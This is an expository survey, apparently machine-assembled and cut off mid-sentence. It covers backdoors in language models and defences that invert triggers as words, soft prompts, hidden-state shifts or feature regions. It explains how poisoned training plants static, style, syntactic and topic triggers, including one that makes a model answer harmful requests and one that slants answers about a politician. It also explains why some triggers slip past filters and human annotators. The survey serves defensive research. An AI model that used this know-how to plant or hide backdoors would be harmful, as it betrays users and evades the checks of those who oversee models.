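# Inverting text backdoors in embedding and hidden-state space

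## Backdoors, triggers and the vectors inside a language model

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone plants during training and that appears only when the input contains a secret feature, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on other inputs, so ordinary testing does not reveal the backdoor. Trigger inversion is a way to look for a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The defender picks a suspected behaviour and uses optimisation to search for an input, or a vector inside the model, that produces it. The name reflects the hope that the search will work backwards from the behaviour to the trigger itself. That hope is reasonable when the trigger is a fixed word, but much less so when it is a writing style, a sentence structure or a topic. For those cases, some researchers instead search the model's internal vector space for a vector, direction or region that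 has the trigger's effect without corresponding to any particular text.

### How a backdoor gets in

The common way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data. The attacker takes some ordinary examples, puts the trigger into their inputs, replaces their correct outputs with the output the attacker wants, and mixes them with untouched examples. Write $x$ for an ordinary input, $y$ for its correct output, $T(x)$ for the same input with the trigger in it, and $y^*$ for the attacker's output. In slightly different notation, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, express the attack as a search for model weights $\theta$ that keep two sums small at once:

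$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_{(x,y)\in D_c} L\big(F_\theta(x),\,y\big)\;+\sum_{(x,y)\in D_p} L\big(F_\theta(T(x)),\,y^*\big)$$

Here $F_\theta$ is the model, $D_c$ the clean examples, $D_p$ the examples the attacker chose to poison, and $L$ the loss, which grows as the output gets further from the desired one. The first sum trains the model to behave normally on clean inputs, and the second trains it to give the attacker's output when the trigger is present. If training succeeds, $F_\theta(x)=y$ and $F_\theta(T(x))=y^*$. These two conditions formally define a backdoored model.

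Two measurements correspond to the two conditions. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the backdoored model gets right. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor behaviour appears. For a classifier, researchers compute ASR only over inputs whose true label is not already the target, because a model that labels a positive review "positive" may simply be classifying it correctly. In *Hidden Killer*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2021) planted backdoors in BERT, a language model often used to classify text, and tested it on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. With a rare word as the trigger, ASR was 100%. Clean accuracy was 90.88%, against 92.20% for a BERT without a backdoor, a gap few users would notice.

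A backdoor in a classifier flips a label, so a hateful post passes as clean or a bad review counts as a good one. Attackers can make generative models misbehave in more ways. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) lists attacks including a trigger that makes a model answer any harmful request containing it, one that steers the sentiment of its answers, and one that makes it write exploitable code. When inverting a backdoor in a news classifier with four labels, a defender can try all four possible targets, but a text generator has no such list, so the defender has to guess the planted behaviour before searching for its trigger. Success is also harder to score. Cheng and colleagues count a generated output as a success when it matches or contains the attacker's predefined answer, which works for a fixed string but poorly when the target is an attitude.

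### One sentence, four triggers

An attacker can put a trigger into the same sentence in very different ways.

| Trigger | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| None | There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer. |
| Inserted rare word | There is no pleasure in watching a cf child suffer. |
| Inserted sentence | I watched this movie. There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer. |
| Bible style | And there is no delight in beholding the affliction of a child. |
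| Sentence structure | When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure. |

The plain sentence and its restructured version come from *Hidden Killer*, and the two insertions follow methods that its experiments used for comparison. The Bible-style line is invented. In a real example from *Mind the Style of Text!* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2021), the style-transfer program STRAP turned "a stunning lyrical work of considerable force and truth" into "a mighty work of the lord, with a mighty work of power and truth".

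The restructured version follows a syntactic template, S(SBAR)(,)(NP)(VP)(.), which records the top two levels of a sentence's parse tree. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) defines S as the whole sentence, SBAR as a subordinate clause such as one beginning with "when", NP as the noun phrase that serves as subject, and VP as the verb phrase. A paraphrasing program can rewrite most sentences to fit this template. The poisoned examples then share the same structure but use different words.

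The Bible style and this template were both chosen deliberately. Qi, Li and colleagues tried six templates and found that rarer ones made better triggers. The most common, a plain subject and predicate, matched 32.16% of the SST-2 training sentences and gave an ASR of 88.90%, while the template above matched 0.01% and gave 96.94%. For style, Qi, Chen and colleagues first trained BERT to distinguish restyled sentences from originals. BERT was most accurate on the Bible style (94.69%) and least accurate on the tweet style (78.43%), and backdoors using these styles reached ASRs of 94.70% and 72.30%, respectively. A good trigger is therefore a feature that the model can easily detect and that ordinary text rarely has.

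The rare word and the inserted sentence are static triggers, made of fixed words, characters or sentences. Style and sentence structure are dynamic triggers, whose wording changes from input to input. *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction and classes one borderline attack as static. In that attack, a language model writes a fluent sentence around chosen trigger words, which stay the same even though the sentence varies.

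In the *Hidden Killer* experiments, inserted trigger words were easier to detect than syntactic triggers. ONION, a filter that deletes words whose removal makes a text much more predictable to a language model, cut the success rate of the rare-word attack on BERT from 100% to 40.30%, but reduced that of the syntactic attack only from 98.18% to 98.02%. When annotators had to separate 40 poisoned sentences from 160 normal ones, their F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 72.50 out of 100 for inserted words and 9.90 for restructured sentences.

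However, a high ASR is harder to interpret for rewritten text, because rewriting a review can change its meaning, while inserting "cf" does not. *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks* (2022) raises the possibility that style transfer changes a sentence's true label, which would make the "flipped" answer correct. In *Mind the Style of Text!*, annotators checked 200 restyled sentences that had fooled a model with no backdoor, and judged that 49.5% kept their original sentiment. The figure should be higher for ordinary triggered inputs, because rewritings that reverse the sentiment are more likely to change a model's answer and so are overrepresented in this sample. Even so, a 95% ASR is weaker evidence of a successful attack for a style trigger than for a rare word.

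Some backdoors are triggered by a topic rather than by particular wording. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) describes Virtual Prompt Injection, in which the attacker collects prompts on a chosen topic, say one politician, and adds an instruction to describe that person negatively. A capable model answers these prompts, and the attacker trains the victim model on the slanted answers paired with the original prompts, without the added instruction. Any question about the politician then acts as the trigger. Other recent triggers include an emotional tone, used in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger* (2026), and paraphrasing of the context by a particular model, used in an attack that *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) mentions.

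Terms for trigger types vary across the field. Das and colleagues call backdoors "syntactically-triggered" if they respond to specific tokens, which would cover triggers like the rare word "cf", and "semantically-triggered" if they respond to meaning. Below, a syntactic trigger always means a sentence structure, and a token like "cf" is a static trigger.

### From words to vectors

A language model computes on vectors, so text must first be converted into them. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, which has about 30,000 entries in BERT. That number selects a row in a table, and the row is the token embedding, the vector that the model takes as input for that token. In the version of BERT that most of these experiments use, the vector is 768 numbers long.

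The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, 12 in this BERT. Each layer has an attention step, which mixes information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward step, which transforms the vector at each position separately. The vector that the model holds for a token after a given layer is that token's hidden state. If $t_i$ is the $i$-th token, $E$ the embedding table and $h_i^{\ell}$ the hidden state after layer $\ell$, then, leaving aside the information about word order that the model also needs,

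$$h_i^{0}=E[t_i],\qquad \big(h_1^{\ell},\dots,h_n^{\ell}\big)=\mathrm{layer}_\ell\big(h_1^{\ell-1},\dots,h_n^{\ell-1}\big).$$

A classifier turns a final hidden state into a score for each label. A generative model turns the last token's final hidden state into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

The token "child" has the same embedding in every sentence, but its hidden state depends on the surrounding text. A property of the whole sentence, such as its structure or tone, therefore cannot be represented in any single token embedding but can show up in hidden states. Qi, Li and colleagues tested this by freezing a victim model, feeding it SST-2 sentences, half of them rewritten by the paraphrasing program, and training a separate classifier on top to identify the rewritten ones. The classifier was right 96.58%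 of the time with BERT and 78.4% with a BiLSTM, an older type of network. The backdoor also had a higher ASR in BERT (98.18% against 93.08%). These results show that the hidden states contain information that distinguishes rewritten sentences, but the test cannot separate the template from other patterns the paraphrasing program introduces, and either could serve as a trigger. The test also does not establish that the backdoor uses the information the classifier found.

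Another advantage of hidden states and embeddings is that a defender can optimise them with gradients. A gradient shows which way to nudge each number in a calculation so that the loss falls. Training uses gradients to adjust weights, but they can also be used to adjust an embedding or a hidden state, because these are lists of real numbers and a small change in them makes a small change in the output. Tokens are numbered arbitrarily and there is nothing between entry 4,012 and entry 4,013, so an optimiser has no gradient to follow from one token to another. If it nudges the embedding of "child", the result is a vector that belongs to no word. The layers above process that vector like any other, but nobody can type it, and the nearest real word may not have the effect the optimiser found. Soft prompts, which are trainable vectors that a developer inserts among the token embeddings to adapt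 a model to a task, also don't have to match real words.

Trying every possible word sequence is feasible only when triggers are very short, because a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens yields 27 trillion three-token sequences. Word-level inversion methods instead optimise a probability for each vocabulary entry and then pick the likely words.

### What the defender has to work with

Zeng and colleagues give a fairly typical account of the defender's position. The attacker fine-tunes a model, plants a backdoor of any type and uploads the result to a model-sharing site such as Hugging Face. The defender, who maintains the site, has the model's weights and a general collection of text, such as Wikipedia passages, but no poisoned examples or inputs that contain the trigger. She has to decide whether the model has a backdoor before anyone deploys it.

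Das and colleagues consider a user who has already downloaded a model and wants to clean it as a precaution. This defender also knows nothing about the trigger, and the defence must not badly damage the model's general ability, because the user still wants to use the model. Das and colleagues assume the attacker is the model's builder, who can poison any share of the training data. Earlier work mostly assumed a weaker attacker, an outsider who could poison 5% or less.

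Knowing the type of trigger can help a defender considerably. Qi, Li and colleagues knew that their own trigger was a sentence structure, so they rewrote every test sentence into the most common template before giving it to BERT. ASR fell from 98.18% to 61.97%, a far better result than ONION's, but clean accuracy dropped by 11.65 points, so they considered the defence impractical. A defender who did not know the type of trigger would have had no reason to choose this rewriting.

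### The basic inversion problem

With weights, clean text and a suspected output $y^*$, the defender can pose the following problem. Take clean inputs $x_1,\dots,x_N$ that the model does not already send to $y^*$, and find one change $\delta$ that sends them all there while staying as small as possible:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(F_\theta(x_i\oplus\delta),\,y^*\big)\;+\;\lambda\,\lVert\delta\rVert$$

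The symbol $\oplus$ means applying the change, $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is its size, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily size counts against success. The first term is close to the second sum in the attacker's training objective. The attacker adjusts the weights for a fixed trigger. The defender leaves the weights alone and searches for a change that has the same effect as the trigger.

The method comes from work on image classifiers. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues took each class in turn and searched for the smallest pattern that would make the classifier assign pictures from every other class to it. They treated a class with an abnormally small pattern as the attacker's target. *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense* (2023) describes the next step, which removes the backdoor by retraining the model on pictures that carry the recovered pattern but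 keep their correct labels.

Both requirements on $\delta$ matter. A small change can fool almost any classifier on a single input, and a change of unlimited size could overwrite the input altogether. A change that is both small and shared by many inputs looks like what *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) calls the "shortcut" to the target label that poisoning creates. This is only statistical evidence of a backdoor, since a model with a low minimum may have acquired such a shortcut from ordinary training.

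The formula also leaves open where $\delta$ lives. It can be a string of words, a few vectors among the token embeddings, or a vector $v$ that the defender adds to the hidden states at some layer. For a static trigger all three are plausible, because the attacker really did add the same thing to every input. A Bible-style rewriting adds nothing constant to the text: $T(x)$ differs from $x$ in most of its words, and differently for each $x$. What could still be constant is the hidden-state shift, the change that the trigger causes inside the model, so that

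$$h^{\ell}(T(x))-h^{\ell}(x)\approx v\quad\text{for most } x.$$

The attacker's objective requires only that triggered inputs produce the target output, so a model could in principle produce it through different internal computations for each input.

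## Why searching for trigger words fails on style and sentence structure

In the basic inversion problem, the change $\delta$ can be a string of words. A defender has good reasons to search for words first, because she can insert a recovered word into clean sentences to count how many change label, and later filter incoming text for it. But gradients do not reach words, because a table lookup converts each word to its embedding.

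### Getting gradients to reach words

One model from TrojAI, a backdoor-scanning competition organised by the US research agency IARPA, has the word "immensity" as its trigger. In *PICCOLO*, Liu, Shen and colleagues used this model to compare ways around the embedding lookup. The crudest is to optimise an embedding directly, without requiring it to match a real word. This produced a vector that sent all 20 test sentences to the target label, but the nearest real word, "lankan", sent only a quarter of them there.

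Another way is to give each unknown token a weight for every entry in the vocabulary and feed the model the weighted average of all the embeddings. Because the weights are continuous, an optimiser can adjust them, and the heaviest tokens can then be read off. GBDA, a method for writing text that fools classifiers, works like this. The tokenizer splits the trigger "immensity" into "im", "men" and "sity", but GBDA chose "im", "van" and "duty", which flipped 70% of the sentences, while the real trigger flipped all of them. GBDA can produce such combinations because it doesn't require the three pieces to come from the same word.

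PICCOLO puts the weights on whole words instead. It builds a copy of the model's input stage in which matrix multiplications replace the lookups. If $w$ is a vector with one entry for each of about 7,000 common words, the embeddings that enter the model are

$$e = w\,M_{w2t}\,M_{t2e}$$

where $M_{w2t}$ records which tokens each word splits into and $M_{t2e}$ is the embedding table. The longest word on the list has seven tokens, so every word gets seven slots, and a meaningless padding token fills the spare ones. For a known word, $w$ is 1 in one position and 0 elsewhere, and the product gives the embeddings that the original model would have looked up. (The copy is exact only if the padding has no effect, which Liu and colleagues assume.) For an unknown trigger word, $w$ holds a probability for each candidate, and the optimiser shifts probability towards words that push clean sentences to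 the suspected label. The pieces "im", "men" and "sity" now rise and fall together. When Liu and colleagues went back to separate tokens, PICCOLO's accuracy on one set of TrojAI models fell from 0.907 to 0.819.

Long triggers remain hard to find even with this encoding. Another TrojAI model has the trigger "discern knew regardlessly commentator ceaseless judgements belief". No single word or pair from it has a high ASR. Three of the words together do, but one of them, "commentator", came only 330th in the optimised ranking. Testing every three-word combination of the top 330 candidates would take nearly six million tests, before considering word order. PICCOLO therefore only lists likely words, then separately tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. Liu and colleagues ran it on 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored, and report an area under the ROC curve of around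 0.9. This is the chance that the scanner ranks a random backdoored model above a random clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. Their adaptation of GBDA scored 0.70.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, kept the weighted average over tokens and worked on making it settle. Their method, DBS, gives trigger slot $i$ the embedding

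$$\tilde e_i=\sum_{j=1}^{p}\alpha_{ij}\,E[j],\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(w_{ij}/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{p}\exp(w_{ik}/\tau)}$$

with $p$ the size of the vocabulary (30,522 for BERT), $w_{ij}$ the numbers the optimiser adjusts, and $\tau$ a setting called the temperature. The formula for $\alpha_{ij}$, known as a softmax, keeps the weights positive and makes them sum to 1. A high temperature makes them nearly equal, and a low one lets the largest take almost everything.

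At the default temperature, the optimiser easily finds blends of tokens with a tiny loss, but these blends don't correspond to real tokens, and it finds them in clean models too. At a low temperature, the solutions are real tokens, but the loss becomes so jagged that the optimiser gets stuck on tokens that barely work. DBS starts at a high temperature and checks the loss at regular intervals. If the loss is below a set bound, DBS halves the temperature and continues from the same point. Otherwise, it multiplies the temperature by five, up to a ceiling of 2, adds random noise to the $w_{ij}$ and continues the search on the smoother loss surface. It keeps a candidate only when one token has all the weight in every slot and the loss is still small.

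This procedure depends on two facts about static triggers. First, the real trigger is a point where a single token has all the weight, so it stays a best solution at every temperature, and cooling narrows the search around it. Second, the attacker has trained the model until the trigger's loss is very small, so a point with a large loss cannot be the trigger. An optimiser usually can't tell whether it is stuck in a local minimum, but here a large loss shows that it is.

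Shen and colleagues evaluated DBS on more than 1,600 models, roughly half of them backdoored. They also used the triggers it recovered to remove backdoors from 20 models for each task, retraining each model to keep its clean behaviour while raising its loss on the target label whenever the trigger is present.

| Task | Detection accuracy, test models | ASR before removal | ASR after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
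| Sentiment classification | 0.954 | 98.0% | 5.1% |
| Name recognition | 0.916 | 95.7% | 3.2% |
| Question answering | 0.905 | 99.8% | 9.1% |

Clean accuracy fell by less than two points on each task. An attacker who knows about DBS can train the model so that the trigger's loss never becomes very small, but this weakens the attack. At a moderate setting, DBS still classified 80–85% of models correctly, while the attack success rate (ASR) dropped to 79–85%. At a stronger setting, DBS did little better than chance, and the backdoor worked only about half the time.

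### Backdoors without fixed words

The models in that table all have static triggers. In 2021 Qi and colleagues published three attacks that don't use fixed words. Two of them, the sentence-structure attack Hidden Killer and the Bible-style attack, succeed almost as often as rare-word triggers do. The third, Combination Lock, uses a paraphrasing model to swap words for near-synonyms. In an example from Liu and colleagues, "almost gags on its own gore" becomes "practically gags around its own gore". The victim model learns to respond to the paraphraser's typical pattern of substitutions, so no single substitution is the trigger.

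Word-level scanners nevertheless have good reported results on two of these attacks, Hidden Killer and Combination Lock. Liu and colleagues report an accuracy of around 0.9 for PICCOLO on both, as well as on static triggers. Shen and colleagues tested DBS on 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each attack and report accuracies of 0.95 for Hidden Killer and 1.00 for Combination Lock. Neither group tested a style-transfer backdoor.

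One likely reason for the success on Hidden Killer is that a sentence template makes certain words more common. The template that Qi and colleagues favoured opens with a subordinate clause, and English has few common ways to begin one. Liu and colleagues describe the trigger as clauses starting with "when you", "if you", "when it" or "if it". A search for words can find "when you", and a model that has learned to respond to the template may also respond somewhat to the words that usually come with it.

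Zeng and colleagues, who built CLIBE to detect dynamic backdoors without searching for words, argue that such successes are unreliable. PICCOLO and DBS both assume that some fixed words will flip most clean inputs to the target label. A dynamic trigger has no such words, only words that often accompany it, and how well these work depends on which clean sentences the defender has. In an appendix, Zeng and colleagues estimate that, for Hidden Killer, the probability of drawing clean samples on which the inverted words reach an ASR of 0.8 is below 0.05.

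A scanner's result can depend on which clean sentences it draws, because the samples are small. DBS needs 20 sentences and PICCOLO up to 20 per label. Suppose that inserting "when you" flips half of all clean sentences. It will then flip at least 16 of a random 20, or 80%, about 0.6% of the time. If it flips 60% of all sentences, that chance rises to about 5%. A phrase with a moderate effect will therefore usually fail an 80% test but occasionally pass it, and a scanner that passes or fails the same model depending on the draw is of little use to someone who scans it once. The optimiser improves its odds by choosing the phrase after seeing the sentences, but a phrase fitted to 20 sentences may do much worse on the next 20.

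DBS's accuracy of 0.95 seems to conflict with these objections, but its detection criterion may explain the result. Shen and colleagues flag a model when the best trigger's average loss falls below a threshold, which they set at 0.3 for Hidden Killer and Combination Lock. With two labels, each unflipped sentence adds at least $\ln 2\approx 0.69$ to the total loss, so an average below 0.3 over 20 sentences allows up to eight unflipped sentences. A phrase that flips only 12 of the 20 can therefore be enough. This is much less demanding than requiring an ASR of 0.8, so DBS may be detecting models in which the leftover words have a moderate effect.

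The threshold is a weakness of the experiment. For the TrojAI models, Shen and colleagues set it using a quarter of the training models. For the newer attacks, they report the accuracy that a given threshold would achieve on the plotted losses. That threshold is 0.3 for Hidden Killer but 1 for SOS, an attack that trains the model to respond only when every trigger word is present. A defender scanning an unfamiliar model doesn't know which attack to set the threshold for. The test sets are also small, so an accuracy of 0.95 means two mistakes in 40 models.

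The two facts that make DBS work on static triggers also don't hold here. If the trigger is a sentence structure, no single-token point is the right answer, so lowering the temperature narrows the search around the best imitation. And a large loss no longer proves that the optimiser is stuck, because there may be nothing better to find. DBS would still raise the temperature and try again, as it does when it has missed a real trigger.

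### Adding a penalty for unnatural text

Making a word-level search favour natural language can address part of this problem. *Semantic and Precise Trigger Inversion* (Xie, He and colleagues, 2025) is based on the observation that attackers often choose triggers that read well, while optimising only for label flips does not favour such triggers. In one TrojAI model, the planted trigger is "tale", but an ordinary search returns "marven" because that word pushes sentences to the target label more strongly.

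Their method, SemInv, scores text with a second language model that predicts each token from those before it. For a text $x$ of $n$ tokens the score is

$$\ell_{\text{sem}}(x)=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p\,(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

and it grows as the text becomes less predictable. Xie and colleagues call this perplexity, although perplexity normally means the exponential of the average over tokens, whereas this sum also grows with length. With $t$ the candidate trigger and $y$ the suspected label, the search minimises

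$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L\big(F_\theta(x\oplus t),\,y\big)\big]+\lambda\Big(\big|\ell_{\text{sem}}(x)-\ell_{\text{sem}}(x\oplus t)\big|+\ell_{\text{sem}}(t)\Big)$$

The first term is the usual inversion loss. The difference inside the bars penalises a trigger that makes the sentence much less or much more predictable, and the last term penalises a trigger that is an unlikely string of words. Like the other methods, SemInv optimises token probabilities. It replaces the exact score of $t$ with its expected value under those probabilities so that gradients can pass through. The experiments used $\lambda = 0.1$, a five-token trigger and a defender with 20 clean samples. With the penalty, the search on the "tale" model found the planted word instead of "marven".

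Like PICCOLO, SemInv adds a second test, which checks whether a recovered trigger's success changes sharply with conditions such as its position in the text. With this test included, Xie and colleagues report an accuracy of 0.942 on the sentiment models in the TrojAI round 6 test set, a gain of 1.84% over the better of PICCOLO and DBS. That gain is smaller than the difference between laboratories' results for DBS. Shen and colleagues had reported 0.954 for DBS on the round 6 test models, which is higher than SemInv's figure, though Xie and colleagues reran DBS with its official code and recommended settings.

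To test stealthier attacks, Xie and colleagues trained 25 clean and 25 backdoored BERT models on IMDB film reviews. The attacks included Hidden Killer, Combination Lock, a rare word, a natural sentence and SOS. They report that SemInv beat the five older methods on most of the attacks, doing best on the rare-word trigger and worst on SOS. With 50 models, a two-point lead is a difference of one model. They had also used 25 clean and 25 backdoored BERT models trained on IMDB to choose the conditions for SemInv's second test. If those were the same models, SemInv was partly tested on its tuning data. Even if they were different, the shared architecture and training data make the comparison easy for SemInv.

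### Whether fluent words amount to a syntactic trigger

A fluency penalty helps when a fixed trigger is hidden in natural wording, as "tale" was, but SemInv cannot represent a sentence structure. The symbol $\oplus$ in its objective means inserting a string into an otherwise unchanged sentence, whereas Hidden Killer rewrites the whole sentence. Inserting "when you" at the front of an earlier example gives "When you there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer", which has the opening words of the template without its structure. If this sentence flips the label, the model is responding at least partly to the words, and its backdoor is less syntactic than its designer intended. If the label does not flip, the search has failed, however natural the recovered phrase is.

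Xie and colleagues use the usual measure of inversion quality, the share of recovered words that match the planted ones. This makes sense for "tale" but has no meaning for S(SBAR)(,)(NP)(VP)(.), which has no list of correct words. Even on TrojAI's fixed triggers, they describe every method's reconstruction accuracy as suboptimal, and they single out triggers that combine several elements as especially difficult. They propose letting the trigger's length vary, which would suit long phrases better but would still treat the trigger as inserted text.

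A phrase like "when you" may be enough for a defender to decide whether to take down a suspicious model, provided that it works far better than any phrase would on a clean model. But a filter for "when you" would block many harmless inputs, because the phrase is common in ordinary writing, and would miss triggered sentences that begin with "if it" or another conjunction.

The published experiments do not show whether retraining on the recovered words removes a style or sentence-structure backdoor. Shen and colleagues retrained only models from TrojAI, where the recovered words could match the planted ones. A Hidden Killer model retrained on sentences with "when you" inserted might lose its response to subordinate clauses generally, or it might only learn to ignore those two words. One could find out by rewriting fresh sentences into the template after the retraining and measuring ASR again.

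Style triggers are probably harder still, because a style is spread over many word choices, any of which can be absent from a given sentence. A word search might still find something in Bible-style text, which has telltale words such as "lord" and "mighty" in the example from Qi and colleagues. The experiments described here include no results for any of the three methods on a style-transfer backdoor, so the evidence on how they handle dynamic triggers comes from one sentence template and one synonym-swapping model.

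### Text generators and triggers made of meaning

The discussion so far assumes a classifier with only a few possible targets. A generator with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens has about $3\times10^{31}$ possible seven-token outputs, far too many for a defender to run trigger inversion on each one.

A defender can search for the attacker's output instead of the trigger. If an attacker trains a generator to produce a particular sentence, the model learns to predict each token of the sentence from the previous ones, and it can keep doing so when the trigger is absent. The defender takes a batch of ordinary prompts, appends the same vocabulary entry to all of them, and checks what the model predicts next. For most entries, the continuation depends on the prompt. If an entry leads to the same continuation with high probability whatever the prompt, it may be the start of a planted output. With a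 vocabulary of 32,000 entries, the defender tests 32,000 starting tokens instead of every possible sentence.

A scanner of this kind works the same way whether the trigger is a word, a style or a clause, because it doesn't search for the trigger. But it requires the backdoor to have a fixed output. Under an attack such as Virtual Prompt Injection, which makes a model write negatively about a chosen politician, the model may use different words in every answer, so there is no single continuation to find. Finding the output also doesn't reveal the trigger, so the defender knows what the model might do but not when.

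Searching for trigger words is even less promising when the trigger is based on meaning, because cues such as the mention of a politician often occur naturally in training data, as *Propaganda via AI?* (2025) points out. A filter for the politician's surname would miss a prompt that uses an office or nickname instead, and a search over word lists might return any of several related terms.

Qin, Hua and colleagues studied this case, considering only triggers with a meaning, such as the year being 2028, and not arbitrary strings. They assumed that the defender knows the backdoor behaviour and wants to find what triggers it. Their methods learn a steering vector rather than search for words. Adding this vector to the model's hidden states produces the backdoor behaviour, and learning it requires no prompts that contain the trigger. To interpret the vector, they compare it with the features of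 a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks hidden states into many components, some of which people can interpret. If the vector closely resembles a feature for future dates, for instance, the trigger probably has something to do with dates. This recovered the trigger in models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

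## What is recovered when a backdoor is inverted as a vector

A defender who stops searching for the trigger's words can recover several other kinds of object, including the steering vector that Qin and colleagues learned. Some of these replace the trigger in the input, while others describe only its effect inside the model or the output it leads to. A method can therefore suppress a backdoor without revealing what triggers it.

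### Four objects an optimiser can return

A **soft prompt** puts trainable vectors $P=(p_1,\dots,p_m)$ beside the embeddings of an ordinary input, and the defender adjusts them until the model produces the suspected output:

$$\min_{P}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\big(F_\theta([P;E(x_i)]),\,y^*\big)$$

Here $[P;E(x_i)]$ is the soft prompt followed by the embeddings of the clean input $x_i$. $P$ substitutes for the trigger because it has the same position and effect. *Simulate and Eliminate* (2024) initializes the prompt to zeros and trains it to make the model's triggered response likely, which assumes that someone has already seen that response. If the trigger is a fixed word, its embeddings are one possible solution, but no $P$ can equal a trigger that is a writing style, such as that of the Bible.

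A soft prompt $P$ can also change a classifier's labels without exploiting a backdoor. In a film-review classifier, vectors that act like the word "wonderful" push reviews towards "positive" whether or not there is a backdoor. *CSO-LLM* (2026) addresses this by minimising $M_t(P)+\lambda C_t(P)$ for each label $t$. $M_t$ is the correct label's probability minus that of $t$, averaged over clean examples from other classes. $C_t$ measures how far $P$ moves the model's internal features towards those of ordinary examples labelled $t$. The search therefore favours vectors that change a review's label without making its internal features resemble those of an ordinary positive review.

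A **hidden-state shift** enters the model higher up. Write $F_{>\ell}$ for everything above layer $\ell$, so that $F_\theta(x)=F_{>\ell}(h^\ell(x))$. The defender looks for one vector $v$ to add to the hidden states of every input:

$$\min_{v}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}L\big(F_{>\ell}(h^\ell(x_i)+v),\,y^*\big)+\lambda\lVert v\rVert$$

The recovered vector is a shift in hidden state that imitates the trigger's internal effect and bypasses the layers that would normally detect the trigger. *BEEAR* (Zeng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) searches for such a shift at the last few tokens of a prompt and then trains the model to resist it. Someone who has the real trigger can compute the shift it causes by comparing hidden states for the original and triggered sentences. If the trigger rewrites the sentence, the two versions usually have different numbers of tokens, so they can be compared only at a position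 they share, such as the last token.

A **target vector** is the output representation to which the attacker sends every triggered input. It matters when the attacker tampers with an encoder, a pretrained model that turns each input into one vector and leaves the labelling to a classifier that someone else adds later. If $g(x)$ is the encoder's output, the attacker trains it so that

$$g(T(x))\approx r\quad\text{for every } x.$$

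The vector $r$ represents the resulting behaviour, as $y^*$ does for a classifier. A defender who knows $r$ knows where the model maps triggered inputs, but not what those inputs have in common before the model processes them. LMSanitator, a defence for language models, tries to recover $r$ itself.

A **direction** is a unit vector $u$ in hidden-state space. It has no length or starting point, so what counts is an input's position along it, the number $u^\top h^\ell(x)$. A defender can use that number as a score, or she can delete this component from a hidden state:

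$$h' = h-(u^\top h)\,u$$

A region is a set $R$ of hidden states with $F_{>\ell}(h)=y^*$ for every $h$ in $R$. It is nearly equivalent to a direction $u$ when $R=\{h: u^\top h\ge c\}$, because the behaviour then appears whenever the score $u^\top h$ reaches the threshold $c$. But $R$ may also be a small pocket that a large step along $u$ overshoots, and many directions may lead into it. A direction that separates triggered inputs from clean ones describes the trigger's internal effect, while a direction along which the output changes describes the behaviour, and the two can differ.

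### Image filters and feature space

The search for backdoors inside the model developed in work on image classifiers, where defenders faced a problem much like the one posed by Bible-style text. An Instagram filter used as a trigger changes almost every pixel, and WaNet, another attack, warps the picture so slightly that people can barely see the change. In *BEAGLE*, Cheng, Tao and colleagues (2023) ran Neural Cleanse on 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each attack. Its accuracy in telling them apart was 0.88 when the trigger was a small coloured patch, 0.55 for one of the filters and 0.65 for WaNet. The pattern it recovered from a WaNet model was so large that it could have been a natural feature of the target class.

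Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, moved the search to the features, meaning the values a network computes in its last convolutional layer. They noticed that triggered images gave a few neurons nearly the same values, whatever else was in the picture. Their method, FeatureRE, therefore describes the backdoor as a region:

$$H=\{a : m\odot a=m\odot t\}$$

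The mask $m$ selects some neurons, $t$ lists the values they must have, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The other neurons can take any value. The paper calls $H$ a hyperplane, although strictly it is one only when $m$ selects a single neuron.

Searching directly for $m$ and $t$ has a drawback. Pixels have a fixed range and old-style triggers are small, so a search over pixels has natural limits. Features have no such limits, and an optimiser might find values that force the target label but that no image would produce. FeatureRE guards against this by training a second network $G$, which alters images, at the same time as it searches for the region:

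$$\min_{G,\,m}\ L\big(F_{>\ell}((1-m)\odot a+m\odot t),\,y^*\big),\qquad t=\text{mean of } m\odot h^\ell(G(x))$$

where $a$ holds the features of a clean image. The values in $t$ have to come from altered images, so each candidate region has inputs that lead near it. FeatureRE also requires $G$ to change images only slightly, the altered images to agree on the masked neurons, and the mask to stay small.

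With ten clean images per class, FeatureRE classified 93% of models correctly on average. Reversing the sign of the masked neurons cut the attack success rate on models with filter, WaNet and similar triggers from 96.76% to 0.26%, with almost no loss of clean accuracy. An attacker who knows the method can train the model so that triggered features are entangled with ordinary ones. Doing so lowered detection accuracy to 65%, but also lowered the model's clean accuracy from 94.34% to 87.36%.

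Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, went further in reconstructing the trigger. A filter that touches every pixel may be a small, fixed change in some other representation of the picture. UNICORN therefore learns an invertible transformation $\phi$ along with the trigger's mask and pattern, and builds triggered images as

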